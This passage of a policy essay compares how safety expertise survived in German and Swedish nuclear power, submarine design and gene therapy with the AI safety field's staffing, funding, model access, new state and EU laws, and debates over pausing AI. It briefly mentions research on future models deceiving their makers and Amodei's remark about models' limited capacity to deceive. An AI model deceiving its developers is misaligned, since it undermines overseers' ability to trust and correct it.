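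Some of what the engineers knew about the engine did concern safety, though. Early F-1s sometimes destroyed themselves when the fuel burned unevenly. The engineers fixed this largely by trial and error, setting off small bombs inside running engines to see whether the flame would become steady again. They settled on a pattern of metal baffles on the plate that sprays fuel into the engine. A drawing shows where the baffles go, but an engineer who wanted to move one would also need to know which other patterns had failed.

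## Can safety expertise be kept while an industry shrinks?

The engineers who revived the F-1's gas generator were recovering knowledge forty years after most of the people who had it had left. Keeping those people employed would have been easier, if someone had been willing to pay them. Governments, shipyards and hospitals have tried to keep experts in fields that had lost their customers or their reputation, with very mixed results.

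### Germany after its last reactor

Germany closed its last three nuclear power plants on 15 April 2023. In August 2020 it had adopted a plan to keep the safety expertise it expected to need afterwards. The federal government (Bundesregierung, 2020) pointed out that closed plants have to be dismantled safely and that spent fuel will stay in temporary stores until the country has a permanent repository. Research reactors were still running. Neighbouring countries planned to keep their nuclear plants and build more, and an accident at one of them could spread fallout over Germany. German officials would then need their own experts to judge the danger. The government also wanted to keep influencing international safety rules, which it could hardly do without people who understood reactors.

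The plan makes 32 recommendations on subjects such as teaching, research, record-keeping and careers. It states that plant owners will not preserve their operating knowledge once dismantling is finished, so it recommends better archives and suggests having newcomers overlap with the people they replace to learn why earlier engineers made their decisions. The plan committed no extra money, so ministries had to pay for everything out of their existing budgets.

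The German federal government could not tell universities to keep their nuclear professors, because the states and the universities decide that. In *Erhalt von Forschungs- und Entwicklungskapazitäten in der Kernforschung* (2019), the government told parliament that it was not holding talks with the states about nuclear research at universities. It relied instead on research grants, funding reactor safety projects at 16 universities and colleges. In 2018, those projects supported 43 doctoral students.

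*Bekanntmachung der Forschungsförderung zur nuklearen Sicherheit* (2025), a call for proposals from Germany's environment ministry (BMUKN), sets out the current funding terms. Universities and research institutes can recover up to 100% of a project's costs, while companies normally have to pay at least half. The ministry particularly wants research on reactors abroad, including new designs. The table, drawn from a report to the German parliament (Bundestag), shows three of the main federal budgets.

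| Spending (€ million) | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training young nuclear safety researchers | 10.7 | 14.3 | 14.9 | 15.7 | 17.5 |
| Safety research on nuclear installations | 38.3 | 40.3 | 38.3 | 38.3 | n/a |
| Nuclear safety, waste and radiation research at the national Helmholtz centres | 43.3 | 38.5 | 38.8 | 39.2 | 39.4 |

Spending on training rose by 64% in four years, or somewhat more than a third after inflation, and almost all of the increase went to reactor safety. Funding for safety research on installations was about the same in 2023 as in 2020, so it lost roughly 14% of its purchasing power. The Helmholtz centres reorganised their programmes in 2021, so their apparent cut that year may partly reflect a change in what they counted.

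Germany is paying to train young researchers, but it is much less clear that they will find permanent jobs. *Stärkung der Universitäten in nuklearen Fächern* (2026), a position paper by the German Chemical Society's (GDCh) nuclear chemists, explains that federal grants usually last three or four years and mostly pay for doctoral theses. They rarely create permanent jobs, which the states pay for, and universities short of money prefer to build up large, fashionable subjects.

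The chemists list what has happened to individual professorships. Establishing a radiochemistry chair shared by Karlsruhe and Heidelberg took more than ten years, and the universities will probably give it to another subject now that its holder has retired. Mannheim has abolished its radiochemistry post. But Berlin's Free University refilled its chair, Karlsruhe created a new one in a related field, and Leipzig and Cottbus each made a joint appointment with a Helmholtz centre. Four gains against two losses is a better record than the paper's gloomy tone suggests. In most of the successful cases, though, the federal government in effect pays the professor, so those appointments depended on getting around the division of responsibility that had blocked the others.

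These appointments are recent and in one subject, but the longer trend is downwards. In atw's *Interview mit Dr. Thomas Walter Tromm* (2024), the head of Karlsruhe's nuclear safety programme said that universities had closed more and more nuclear professorships over the previous twenty years. KernD, the industry's association, says there are already gaps in neutronics, the study of how neutrons behave in a reactor. Kompetenzverbund Kerntechnik, a group of research centres, universities and companies, warned in *Entwicklungen und Bedarfe der Reaktorsicherheit* (2025) that whole specialisms were disappearing. It also noted that German firms such as Framatome's local branch now do more of their work for foreign reactors, which keeps some experts employed in Germany.

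In February 2026 the government's three advisory commissions on radiation protection, reactor safety and waste made their first joint appeal, *Kompetenzen für Sicherheit und Fortschritt* (SSK, RSK und ESK, 2026). They wrote that Germany had been on the way to losing this expertise for years, and asked the federal and state governments to carry out the 2020 plan consistently. Almost everyone who has issued such a warning works in the field and would benefit from more funding. But the commissions advise the ministry responsible for much of the plan, and they evidently didn't think the plan had solved the problem.

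### Sweden and Italy

In 1980 Sweden voted to give up nuclear power, but it kept most of its reactors running for decades, so the industry could still pay for expertise. In 1992 the nuclear companies and the regulator set up a centre to support teaching and doctoral research at three universities. A fee on nuclear electricity pays for waste disposal and the related research. The utilities' waste company has worked on burying spent fuel since the 1970s, and the government approved its repository at Forsmark in January 2022. This gave geologists and materials scientists one continuous task for over forty years, regardless of political support for reactors.

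Design know-how had no such protection. From 1987 to 2006, Swedish law prohibited people from drawing up plans, estimating costs or ordering equipment for a new reactor in the country. Opponents called the law the "thought ban". Sweden's reactor builder had finished its last plant in 1985. When the state utility Vattenfall wanted new reactors in the 2020s, it shortlisted an American and a British design, though a country of Sweden's size might well have bought from abroad anyway.

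Sweden didn't take the expertise it had kept for granted. In 2019, while Germany was still writing its plan, Sweden's advisory council on nuclear waste commissioned a memo about it from Oxford Research, *Tysklands koncept för kompetensförsörjning* (2019).

Italy is a harder test because it closed all its reactors after Chernobyl and voted against nuclear power again in 2011. The German chemists still cite it as a good example, with high-quality nuclear research and engineering courses. Several Italian universities kept teaching the subject, and the reactor company Ansaldo found work at Cernavodă in Romania. A small community of experts can apparently survive on teaching and foreign contracts. But having experts was not enough to complete the cleanup. By 2025, Italy had still not finished dismantling its four old plants or chosen a site for its waste.

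### How many designers are enough?

Nuclear submarine builders have one main customer and can go decades between designs, which makes expertise hard to keep. In 2007 the US Navy had no new nuclear submarine to design, for the first time since it started building them. RAND, an American research institute, warned in *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007) that losing the ability to design them could make the next class late, expensive and less safe.

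RAND's *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* found it cheaper for a shipyard to keep more designers than it currently needed than to let them leave and hire new ones when work resumed. According to the report, if the next design started in 2014 and took 15 years, the Electric Boat yard would spend least overall by keeping at least 800 designers and engineers. The trade site DefenceTalk gives the equivalent number for the other yard, Northrop Grumman's, as about 1,050.

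Such figures describe the cheapest team under particular assumptions, though people sometimes treat them as the smallest team that can keep a skill alive. A smaller team might keep the skill but cost more in the end because it would take so long to grow. If each experienced designer can train one newcomer at a time and the training takes three years, the team can double every three years. A yard that kept 800 designers would then reach 3,200 in six years, while one that kept 200 would need twelve.

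Keeping 800 designers through a five-year gap, at $200,000 a year each, would cost roughly $160 million a year, or $800 million in total. The extra cost would be lower, since some of them would have other design work to do. RAND preferred to avoid the gap by starting the next design by 2009 and spreading it over 20 years, but a submarine designed that slowly may be out of date when it enters service.

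Britain had already tried the other option. It ordered the first of its Vanguard missile submarines in 1986 but didn't order the first boats of its next class, the Astutes, until 1997. Work had become scarce at the end of the Cold War, and many designers had left. In 2003 the government had to renegotiate the contract, and Electric Boat sent engineers from America to help. By 2009 the first Astute was almost five years late, and the first three were about £1.35 billion, or 53%, over budget. Safety may have suffered too. The Guardian reported in 2012 that HMS Astute had leaked during a dive because somebody had fitted a pipe cap made of the wrong metal, although the construction records listed the right one.

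The gap in orders doesn't explain all of this. The builder was using new three-dimensional design software, and the Ministry of Defence had given it responsibilities the ministry used to hold itself. The ministry had also cut its own submarine design and management staff to save money, as RAND noted in its British study, so fewer people there could spot trouble. Schank, Riposo and colleagues (2005), in *The United Kingdom’s Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1*, advised the ministry to schedule future orders early and to keep a core of designers, engineers and draughtsmen when demand was low.

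The Americans more or less followed RAND's advice. By the end of 2008, Electric Boat was working on parts of the next missile submarine, the Columbia class. Britain paid for some of that work because its own new submarines would use the same missile compartment. But in 2024 the US Navy expected the first Columbia to be 12 to 16 months late, largely because a turbine generator and the bow were late. The Navy had kept its designers, but this did not help it keep suppliers and shipyard workers.

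### The American universities recover

American nuclear engineering departments lost most of their federal research support in the early and mid-1990s, when undergraduate enrolment was already falling. The Department of Energy began to rebuild that support in 1998, and its university programme grew from about $7 million that year to about $27 million in 2006. The programme paid for research grants, scholarships, fellowships, and fuel and equipment for university reactors. From 2002, groups of universities also received grants to share their reactors.

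Undergraduate enrolment recovered from 480 in 1999 to about 1,900 in 2007. The timing fits the funding well, because the recovery began before Congress offered subsidies for new reactors in 2005 and before companies applied to build any. It also fits the job market, because employers were already short of nuclear engineers when the NRC started extending reactors' licences by 20 years in 2000. A student could see that plants due to close in the 2010s would now need staff into the 2030s.

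Later events help to separate the two. In 2006 the Bush administration proposed to end the university programme, arguing that it had met its enrolment target, but Congress continued the funding. From 2009 the department reserved up to a fifth of its nuclear research budget for universities, which was worth far more than the old programme. Bachelor's degrees still fell by 27% between 2019 and 2022, after utilities had abandoned most of their plans for new reactors, while doctorates reached a record. The fall suggests that federal money was not what attracted undergraduates.

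Research grants pay doctoral students' salaries, so it makes sense that the number of doctorates follows grant funding. Most undergraduates pay their own way and need to expect a job when they graduate. Federal money probably kept departments, reactors and professors in place, and better job prospects then attracted students. Without that money, students would have had fewer programs to enter.

### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

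A death caused a backlash against the whole field of gene therapy research, but the field later recovered. Gene therapy treats inherited diseases by giving patients a working copy of the gene that is faulty in them. Doctors usually deliver it inside a viral vector, a virus altered to carry the gene into cells without spreading.

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. On 13 September 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a high dose of an altered adenovirus, a relative of viruses that cause colds. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates American drug trials, found that his ammonia level had been above the trial's own limit for participants. The team had also failed to report some earlier patients' side effects promptly,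 and the consent form didn't mention that monkeys had died after receiving a similar altered virus.

In January 2000 the FDA halted all the gene therapy trials at the university's institute, and other centres suspended similar trials. When the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, asked researchers about past problems, they disclosed 691 serious adverse events in trials using adenoviruses, only 39 of which they had reported on time. The death had exposed a weakness in oversight, which the NIH and the FDA partly repaired by tightening monitoring.

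Investors lost interest in gene therapy, though many would have left anyway because biotechnology shares crashed in the spring of 2000. The number of new trials worldwide fell by roughly a quarter between 1999 and 2003, then took about three more years to recover. Public agencies and patients' charities kept funding research. In France and Italy, much of the charity money came from annual television appeals.

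James Wilson, who had led the Pennsylvania institute, could no longer run trials in people, but his laboratory kept working, partly with money from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. His team looked for vectors that would provoke a weaker immune reaction, concentrating on adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), which are not known to cause disease. By 2004 they had found several new types in monkey and human tissue. One of them, AAV9, can reach nerve cells from the bloodstream and became the basis of Zolgensma. The FDA approved Zolgensma in 2019 for spinal muscular atrophy, a disease whose severe form usually kills children before they are two.

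The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia also preserved expertise, but more deliberately. Katherine High, a doctor there, had been developing an AAV treatment for haemophilia with the company Avigen. When Avigen withdrew from the field, the hospital set up its own gene therapy centre under High and recruited Fraser Wright, who had developed Avigen's manufacturing methods. Much of the skill of making a clean, consistent vector was tacit, and the hospital kept it by hiring Wright. The new centre made the vector for trials of Luxturna, a treatment for inherited blindness that in 2017 became the first gene therapy for an inherited disease to win FDA approval.

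Researchers also learned from a second disaster. From 1999, doctors in Paris and London treated 20 boys who had been born with almost no immune system, using a different type of virus that inserts itself into the patient's DNA. Most recovered, but five later developed leukaemia and one of those died. The virus had landed near genes that can cause cancer and switched them on. The FDA suspended 27 American trials in January 2003. Scientists then redesigned the virus by removing the sequences that had switched on neighbouring genes.

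None of this made gene therapy safe in general. AAVs caused few serious problems at low doses, but treating muscles throughout the body requires very high doses. Four boys with a rare muscle disease died after receiving an AAV treatment in a trial run by the company Audentes. Three of them had received about $3 \times 10^{14}$ viral particles per kilogram of body weight, about 500 times Gelsinger's dose of $6 \times 10^{11}$, though of a milder virus. In 2025 two teenagers with muscular dystrophy died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, an approved AAV treatment, and the FDA later restricted it to patients who could still walk.

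Wilson had warned of this danger. In January 2018 his team reported that a very high dose of a similar vector had caused fatal liver failure in a monkey and nerve damage in piglets. He also resigned as an adviser to a company that was planning a high-dose trial. The field had kept people who could find the hazard before patients died of it, but some companies went ahead anyway. More expertise wouldn't have settled how much risk to take, and the companies weren't necessarily reckless, since many of these boys would have died young without treatment.

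### What kept the skills alive

In the successful cases, the money came from sources that didn't depend on the industry's current sales. Charities and public agencies paid for safer vectors after many investors had left, and the US government supported nuclear departments while utilities were ordering no reactors. Sweden's nuclear industry pays a waste fee, but the law sets the fee and restricts what it can be spent on. Public money isn't enough by itself, since German reactor research receives it too and its advisers still think the country is losing expertise.

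The experts also had real work to do. Swedish geologists had a repository to plan, High's team had patients to treat, and Electric Boat's designers could start early on a submarine the Navy would need. Germany has work of this kind in dismantling and waste disposal, but it has no power reactors of its own for young reactor specialists to practise on. Foreign reactors can provide some of that practice, as they did for Ansaldo, if other countries keep building them.

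Where expertise survived, someone also offered the next generation a career. German grants pay for a doctorate, but the researcher may have to leave the field afterward. American students returned when they could expect jobs, and a hospital hired Avigen's specialist before his skills faded. In both of these cases, an institution was still there to employ people when prospects improved.

These cases are easier to find because the fields survived. Patients with fatal inherited diseases wanted gene therapy to succeed, and navies wanted submarines, but hardly anyone wanted more hydrogen airships. Preserving research and teaching can also cost much less than keeping a large design team. The American university programme cost less than $30 million a year at its height before 2007, while keeping 800 submarine designers at one shipyard could cost five times as much.

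## How much does AI safety work depend on the AI industry?

Like gene therapy, AI safety gets support from charities and public agencies as well as companies. But the biggest donors owe part of their wealth to AI shares, and public researchers usually need a company's agreement to test its newest model.

People who work on AI safety try to work out what an AI system could do, whether it will behave as its makers intend, and how to limit the damage if it doesn't. Much of their work concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. They run evaluations, tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, often before its release. Most do research or oversight, but those who build safeguards into a company's models are closer to reactor designers, and those who watch a running service for misuse are closer to reactor operators.

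### Who does the work

In the most detailed public count, from September 2025, about 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations focused on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. The table gives rounded figures by employer.

| Employer | Technical work | Policy, governance and advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | 90 | 20 |
| Other companies | 75 | 0 |
| Non-profits and similar groups | 280 | 330 |
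| Universities | 130 | 55 |
| Governments | 50 | 85 |

On these figures, the frontier companies employed only a tenth of the field, which is almost certainly too low. The count included 30 technical staff at Google DeepMind, whose safety team probably had more than 40, and no policy staff at Anthropic. It missed many Chinese institutes, and people who do safety research without calling it that, such as an academic who splits the week evenly between making language models more capable and making them harder to misuse. It also overcounted in places, listing one non-profit twice and including some broader university centres that work mostly on other questions about AI.

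No equally complete count seems to exist for 2026. If technical staff kept growing at 21% a year, the long-run rate in the same data, there would now be about 750. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated from AI companies' staffing that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which means a few hundred. That is compatible with the earlier count if the count missed many company employees.

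All of these numbers are small by the standards of older industries. The NRC, which oversees fewer than 100 reactors, has around 2,500 employees, more than twice as many as the whole AI safety field had in 2025.

### Who pays

Frontier companies pay their safety staff out of sales and investors' money, and they publish little about how much they spend. Safety spending is also hard to separate from product spending. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer and easier to sell, much as better maintenance made reactors both safer and more profitable. A company short of money would have more reason to keep that engineer than somebody who studies how a future model might deceive its makers.

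Philanthropists give hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety, and roughly 30 to 60 people decide where the money goes. Probably well over half of it comes from one organisation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune at Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another large donor to the field, led Anthropic's first big funding round.

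Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, 40% of it in AI shares, and gives away 5% a year, or $500 million. If those shares lose 80% of their value, the foundation has $6.8 billion left and its grants fall to $340 million, a drop of about a third. That is a serious cut, but much milder than what happens to a start-up whose investors withdraw. Safety funding can also grow when the industry does well. Anthropic filed to go public in 2026, and people in the field expect newly rich employees to give away more money than existing grantmakers can easily handle.

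Governments are the main source of money with no direct link to AI shares. The table compares three public bodies.

| Body | Staff | Money | Basis for testing companies' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical | £66 million a year, with £120 million more announced | Companies' agreement |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | About 40 at most, on its 2026 budget | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | Companies' agreement |
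| EU AI Office | Over 125, of whom about 50 work on safety and governance | Part of the EU budget | Law, since August 2026 |

Britain's AI Security Institute is the strongest of the three technically. It has priority access to publicly funded computers worth more than £1.5 billion and can award over £15 million in grants. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million in October.

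The American centre, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute and was recently renamed CAISSI, because the president ordered federal agencies in September to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, describes the resulting confusion). Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, also counts half of a two-year $10 million loan, which brings the total to $15 million, about the same as the Chemical Safety Board's budget. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000, so $15 million would pay for about 43 technical employees if the centre bought nothing else, including computing time.

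People in Washington seem to agree that this isn't enough. The White House asked for $27 million for 2027, and FedScoop reported in July that the president's science adviser supported giving the centre more. IFP estimates it needs $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a bill to establish the centre in law would authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because he couldn't yet say how much was right. The centre can't spend authorised money until Congress appropriates it, and in early December it was probably still running on its 2026 budget under the temporary spending law.

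IFP also calculates that the United States would be spending $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of government spending as Britain does. That looks too high. Britain's £66 million is about 0.005% of its government's spending, and the same share of American federal spending would be roughly $350 million, which is still far more than the United States spends now.

CAISI's leadership has also been unsteady. Chris Fall resigned as director in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). An institute with a few dozen experts can lose much of its knowledge when a handful of them leave, even without an accident or budget cut.

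Publicly funded safety work can still depend on AI companies. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from taxpayers and up to £200 million in free use of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If AI companies ran into trouble, the lab would keep its staff but lose its free models. The chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds risky research, took a lobbying job with Anthropic and planned to stay on as chair. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) called this "a clear conflict of interest".

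### Getting at the models

A nuclear inspector can enter any American reactor, but someone who wants to examine a frontier model usually needs the company's permission. The companies keep the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, on their own computers and let customers send the model questions over the internet. Customers can test much of a model's behaviour this way, but only after its release and with the company's safeguards in place. They can't see what the model was like halfway through training, or how the company's own staff use it.

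Companies voluntarily give the UK institute their models before release. In September, after a serious incident at OpenAI, the same Commons committee asked the government whether such voluntary commitments were still enough. Even government agencies can lack access. According to IFP, the American agency that defends power grids and other critical infrastructure against hackers still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it, although the model was much better at cyberattacks than earlier ones.

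Access to a company's data also has limits. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because the company thought it could help other developers go faster. Other researchers therefore can't check some of what METR's staff learned.

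Open-weight models make researchers much less dependent on the AI industry. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, study its internal workings, retrain it, or remove its safeguards to see what it can do. The AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on cyber tasks and found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. NIST has also assessed GLM-5.2, without needing the developer's permission.

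A researcher without industry contacts can study models that are about half a year old, at least in this area. That age is probably fine for studying a question like how a network represents a lie, but it's a serious handicap for anyone trying to warn of a new danger before it reaches the public. The open models also come from companies, which may stop publishing them. Researchers would still have the copies they had already downloaded, though these would slowly become out of date.

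Large experiments also need a lot of computing power. Congress is considering a bill to make the National AI Research Resource, a shared public facility that began as a pilot in 2024, permanent. Obernolte, who also sponsored that bill, told colleagues he worried that advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors" by large companies.

### Work that the law requires

AI law has begun to require safety work, as process safety law did in the chemical industry. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's article that month, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The Commission's AI Office therefore has legal power that the British institute lacks, but it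 has far fewer people who know how to test a model.

In the United States the states have gone first. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) sets out the main duties:

| Law | In force | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
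| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits should create work for experts outside the companies, which the other duties mostly don't. They may not create many jobs, though, because there are only a few frontier developers, whereas OSHA's 1992 rule affected a vast number of plants. If eight developers each needed ten auditors for three months a year, the whole country would need the equivalent of 20 full-time auditors.

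These duties could also disappear more easily than a reactor owner's. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company whose sales collapsed could fall below that threshold and still have the model that made it worth regulating, but an idle reactor full of fuel needs guards and inspectors whatever its owner earns. Congress could remove the duties too. Obernolte and a Democratic colleague, Lori Trahan, have drafted a federal framework that would override many state AI laws and set its own rules for frontier models.

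### How it differs from nuclear engineering

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI and sorts them into four subjects, including arms races, international treaties and domestic safety rules. The supply of experts isn't one of the four. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is general-purpose and harder to detect, and that private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that such differences can make a comparison useful, because they show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Comparing the two workforces can be useful for the same reason.

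Training takes much less time in AI safety than in nuclear engineering, where it takes at least eight years to turn a first-year student into a professor. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists funded programmes for newcomers to AI research, most of which require neither a doctorate nor previous machine learning publications. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were due to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, roughly twice as many as worked in the whole field a year earlier. More people want to join than there are places, and many of those fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

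AI safety lacks people to supervise newcomers. The field had only about 400 people in 2022, so at least 64% of those working in it in 2025 had joined since then. Employers say they struggle to find senior researchers and research managers, and they turn down promising juniors because nobody has time to teach them. Losing a hundred experienced people would hurt AI safety far more than a year without recruits. Nuclear engineering had the opposite problem in 1990, with plenty of old professors and few young ones.

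More of the knowledge in AI safety is written down. Researchers publish papers, code and data, and outsiders can often rerun an experiment within days. The UK institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and NIST is asking for comments on draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. If every evaluator quit tomorrow, their successors would have a far better start than the engineers who took apart the F-1. But companies keep a good deal secret, and written knowledge about AI goes out of date quickly. A test designed for a 2023 model may be too easy to reveal anything about a 2026 one, whereas the results of a 1970s experiment on cooling water still apply to a reactor running today.

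The skills also transfer well. A person who can evaluate language models can find work improving them, or in cybersecurity or ordinary software. That makes it easy to leave if the money runs out, and other jobs are a considerable attraction even in good times. About one in five early graduates of MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, did not go on to work in AI safety. Transferable skills also make it easy to come back. Airship engineers who moved to aeroplanes fell out of practice with gasbags, but a safety researcher who spends three years building AI products will probably return knowing more about the technology.

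AI safety has few physical facilities to lose. Researchers can rent computers by the hour, and no technician has to maintain an ageing rig between experiments. The nearest equivalent of a closed test reactor is a model that a company withdraws. If the company deletes the weights, or goes bankrupt and a buyer refuses to share them, outside researchers can't repeat old experiments on that model.

AI now does part of the research. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure covers all its AI research, not just safety. If safety research follows the same trend, a field that lost half its staff might lose less than half its output. Senior researchers who can tell a good result from a merely plausible one would matter even more.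 Safety research would also depend more on the industry, because researchers would need the companies' models as assistants as well as subjects, whereas nuclear scientists never needed reactor builders to help with their calculations.

### Fewer students of computing

Many AI safety researchers start out in computer science, and fewer American students are studying it. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026). Over two years, enrolment in the field fell by 18% among undergraduates and 27% among graduate students, while undergraduate enrolment in all subjects rose slightly.

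Enrolment was already falling before the AI incidents of 2026, so the dates don't fit a repeat of nuclear engineering's decline after Three Mile Island. An 18% fall over two years, with a 12% fall in the second, implies a fall of nearly 7% in the first, in autumn 2025. Press reports blame the loss of entry-level programming jobs to AI. That is an interpretation, since enrolment figures don't record students' reasons, and tighter rules on foreign students may also have reduced graduate enrolment. But it matches the behaviour of nuclear engineering students, who seem to have cared more about jobs than about accidents.

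Unlike nuclear students, who left an industry that had stopped growing, computing students are leaving during an AI boom, and partly because of it. AI safety fellowships have so many applicants that the loss is unlikely to affect the field soon. Someone who chose another degree over computing in autumn 2026 would otherwise have graduated around 2030 and needed several more years to become the kind of senior researcher the field is already short of.

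## Would a backlash after an AI incident weaken oversight and safety research?

A backlash could shrink the AI safety field within months because researchers can change jobs easily, but the field might also recover quickly because newcomers don't take long to train. Nobody knows yet, because no AI accident has driven customers and investors away. People have argued about the question for years, and a series of incidents at leading AI companies in 2026 gave them some evidence.

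### The fear of a "Chernobyl moment"

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) that a single large AI disaster could turn Americans against the technology, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned them against nuclear power. The full article, in Just Security, predicts that this backlash would bring a "wave of restrictive regulations that stifle innovation" and let China get ahead.

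CNAS worried about a backlash's effect on innovation, but didn't claim that it would shrink safety research or oversight. It also feared that the government would lose AI experts, because the Trump administration reportedly planned to dismiss 500 employees of NIST, which housed the AI Safety Institute. Those planned dismissals were budget cuts that came before any disaster. CNAS wanted the government to keep those experts, regulate lightly and set up a central system for reporting AI incidents.

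The nuclear evidence from CNAS is weaker than it looks. CNAS cites an analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, but American orders had collapsed before the accident, and Csereklyei found a lasting effect only in the United States. Demand for AI companies' products is also growing in 2026, so these companies resemble the chemical industry after Bhopal more than reactor builders in 1979.

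The case for expecting a backlash to harm safety work also relies on the premise that safety jobs depend on the industry's money, both directly and through donors who hold AI shares. If investors left, companies would probably first cut the researchers whose work brings in no revenue, and donors would have less to give to anyone who lost a job. Recruits might also avoid a field with a bad reputation. The 1986 committee on nuclear safety research thought this had happened in the nuclear field, though it gave no numbers.

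People who expect a backlash to help reply that accidents create budgets and legal duties. In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022), the pseudonymous writer lc expected a company blamed for a major disaster to close all its AI research, and Congress to create a regulator like the FDA. The company's safety researchers would then lose their jobs while the new regulator hired evaluators. Rob Bensinger answered in the same discussion that nobody knows what would happen. He thought a disaster might speed up or slow down AI development, and wouldn't by itself make a society handle the problem well.

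After Three Mile Island, the NRC kept its new inspectors but later lost most of its research money. The evidence that accidents bring lasting support is therefore much stronger for inspection than for research. This matters for AI safety because most people in the field do research or policy work, and few hold jobs that the law requires.

### Would a pause starve safety research?

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that a government moratorium would make safety research worse. Researchers improve a model's behaviour by trial and error. If governments had frozen AI at the level of GPT-4, one of the most capable models at the time, researchers could have tested their ideas only on models that Belrose thought already behaved about as well as they could.

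Belrose argued that before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing resembling a general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they worked mostly on theory, much of which Belrose considers useless or misleading. In Belrose's view, a pause would bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become established because nobody could test them. Belrose also expected governments to require approval for safety research in case it made models more capable, and thought this would slow the research much as the FDA slows medical research.

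All of this could happen without anyone losing a job. Belrose predicted that researchers would have less to learn from, which is more like the closing of nuclear test reactors than the loss of new students.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants AI development to slow down, but he partly agrees with Belrose about 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause made little sense then because models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. Studying those dangers at the time, he argues, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a lot, and that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

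Amodei's proposal, which he calls pacing, would also let companies keep training models. They would spend more time making each one safe, and outside evaluators would check that they had. Belrose's objection is much weaker against this than against a freeze at GPT-4, because researchers would still get new models, only more slowly. The objection would be strong again if pacing turned into a freeze, or if governments denied outside researchers access to the newest models.

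Belrose also objected that chips would keep improving during a pause. When it ended, companies could suddenly train much more powerful models, and safety researchers would have little time to react. Belrose used a rate at which the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. At that rate, companies could buy 16 times as much for the same money after a ten-year pause, but only about 1.3 times as much after one year and about 1.7 times as much after two. This is therefore a good argument against a long pause, but not against a short slowdown.

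In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) argues for slowing down because safety progress takes time, and people will fail if they build each generation of AI before they know how to make it safe. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity.) In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a statement, quoted by Reece (2026), that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published the following month, discusses how one country could begin by controlling when its companies develop AIs above a set level of capability.

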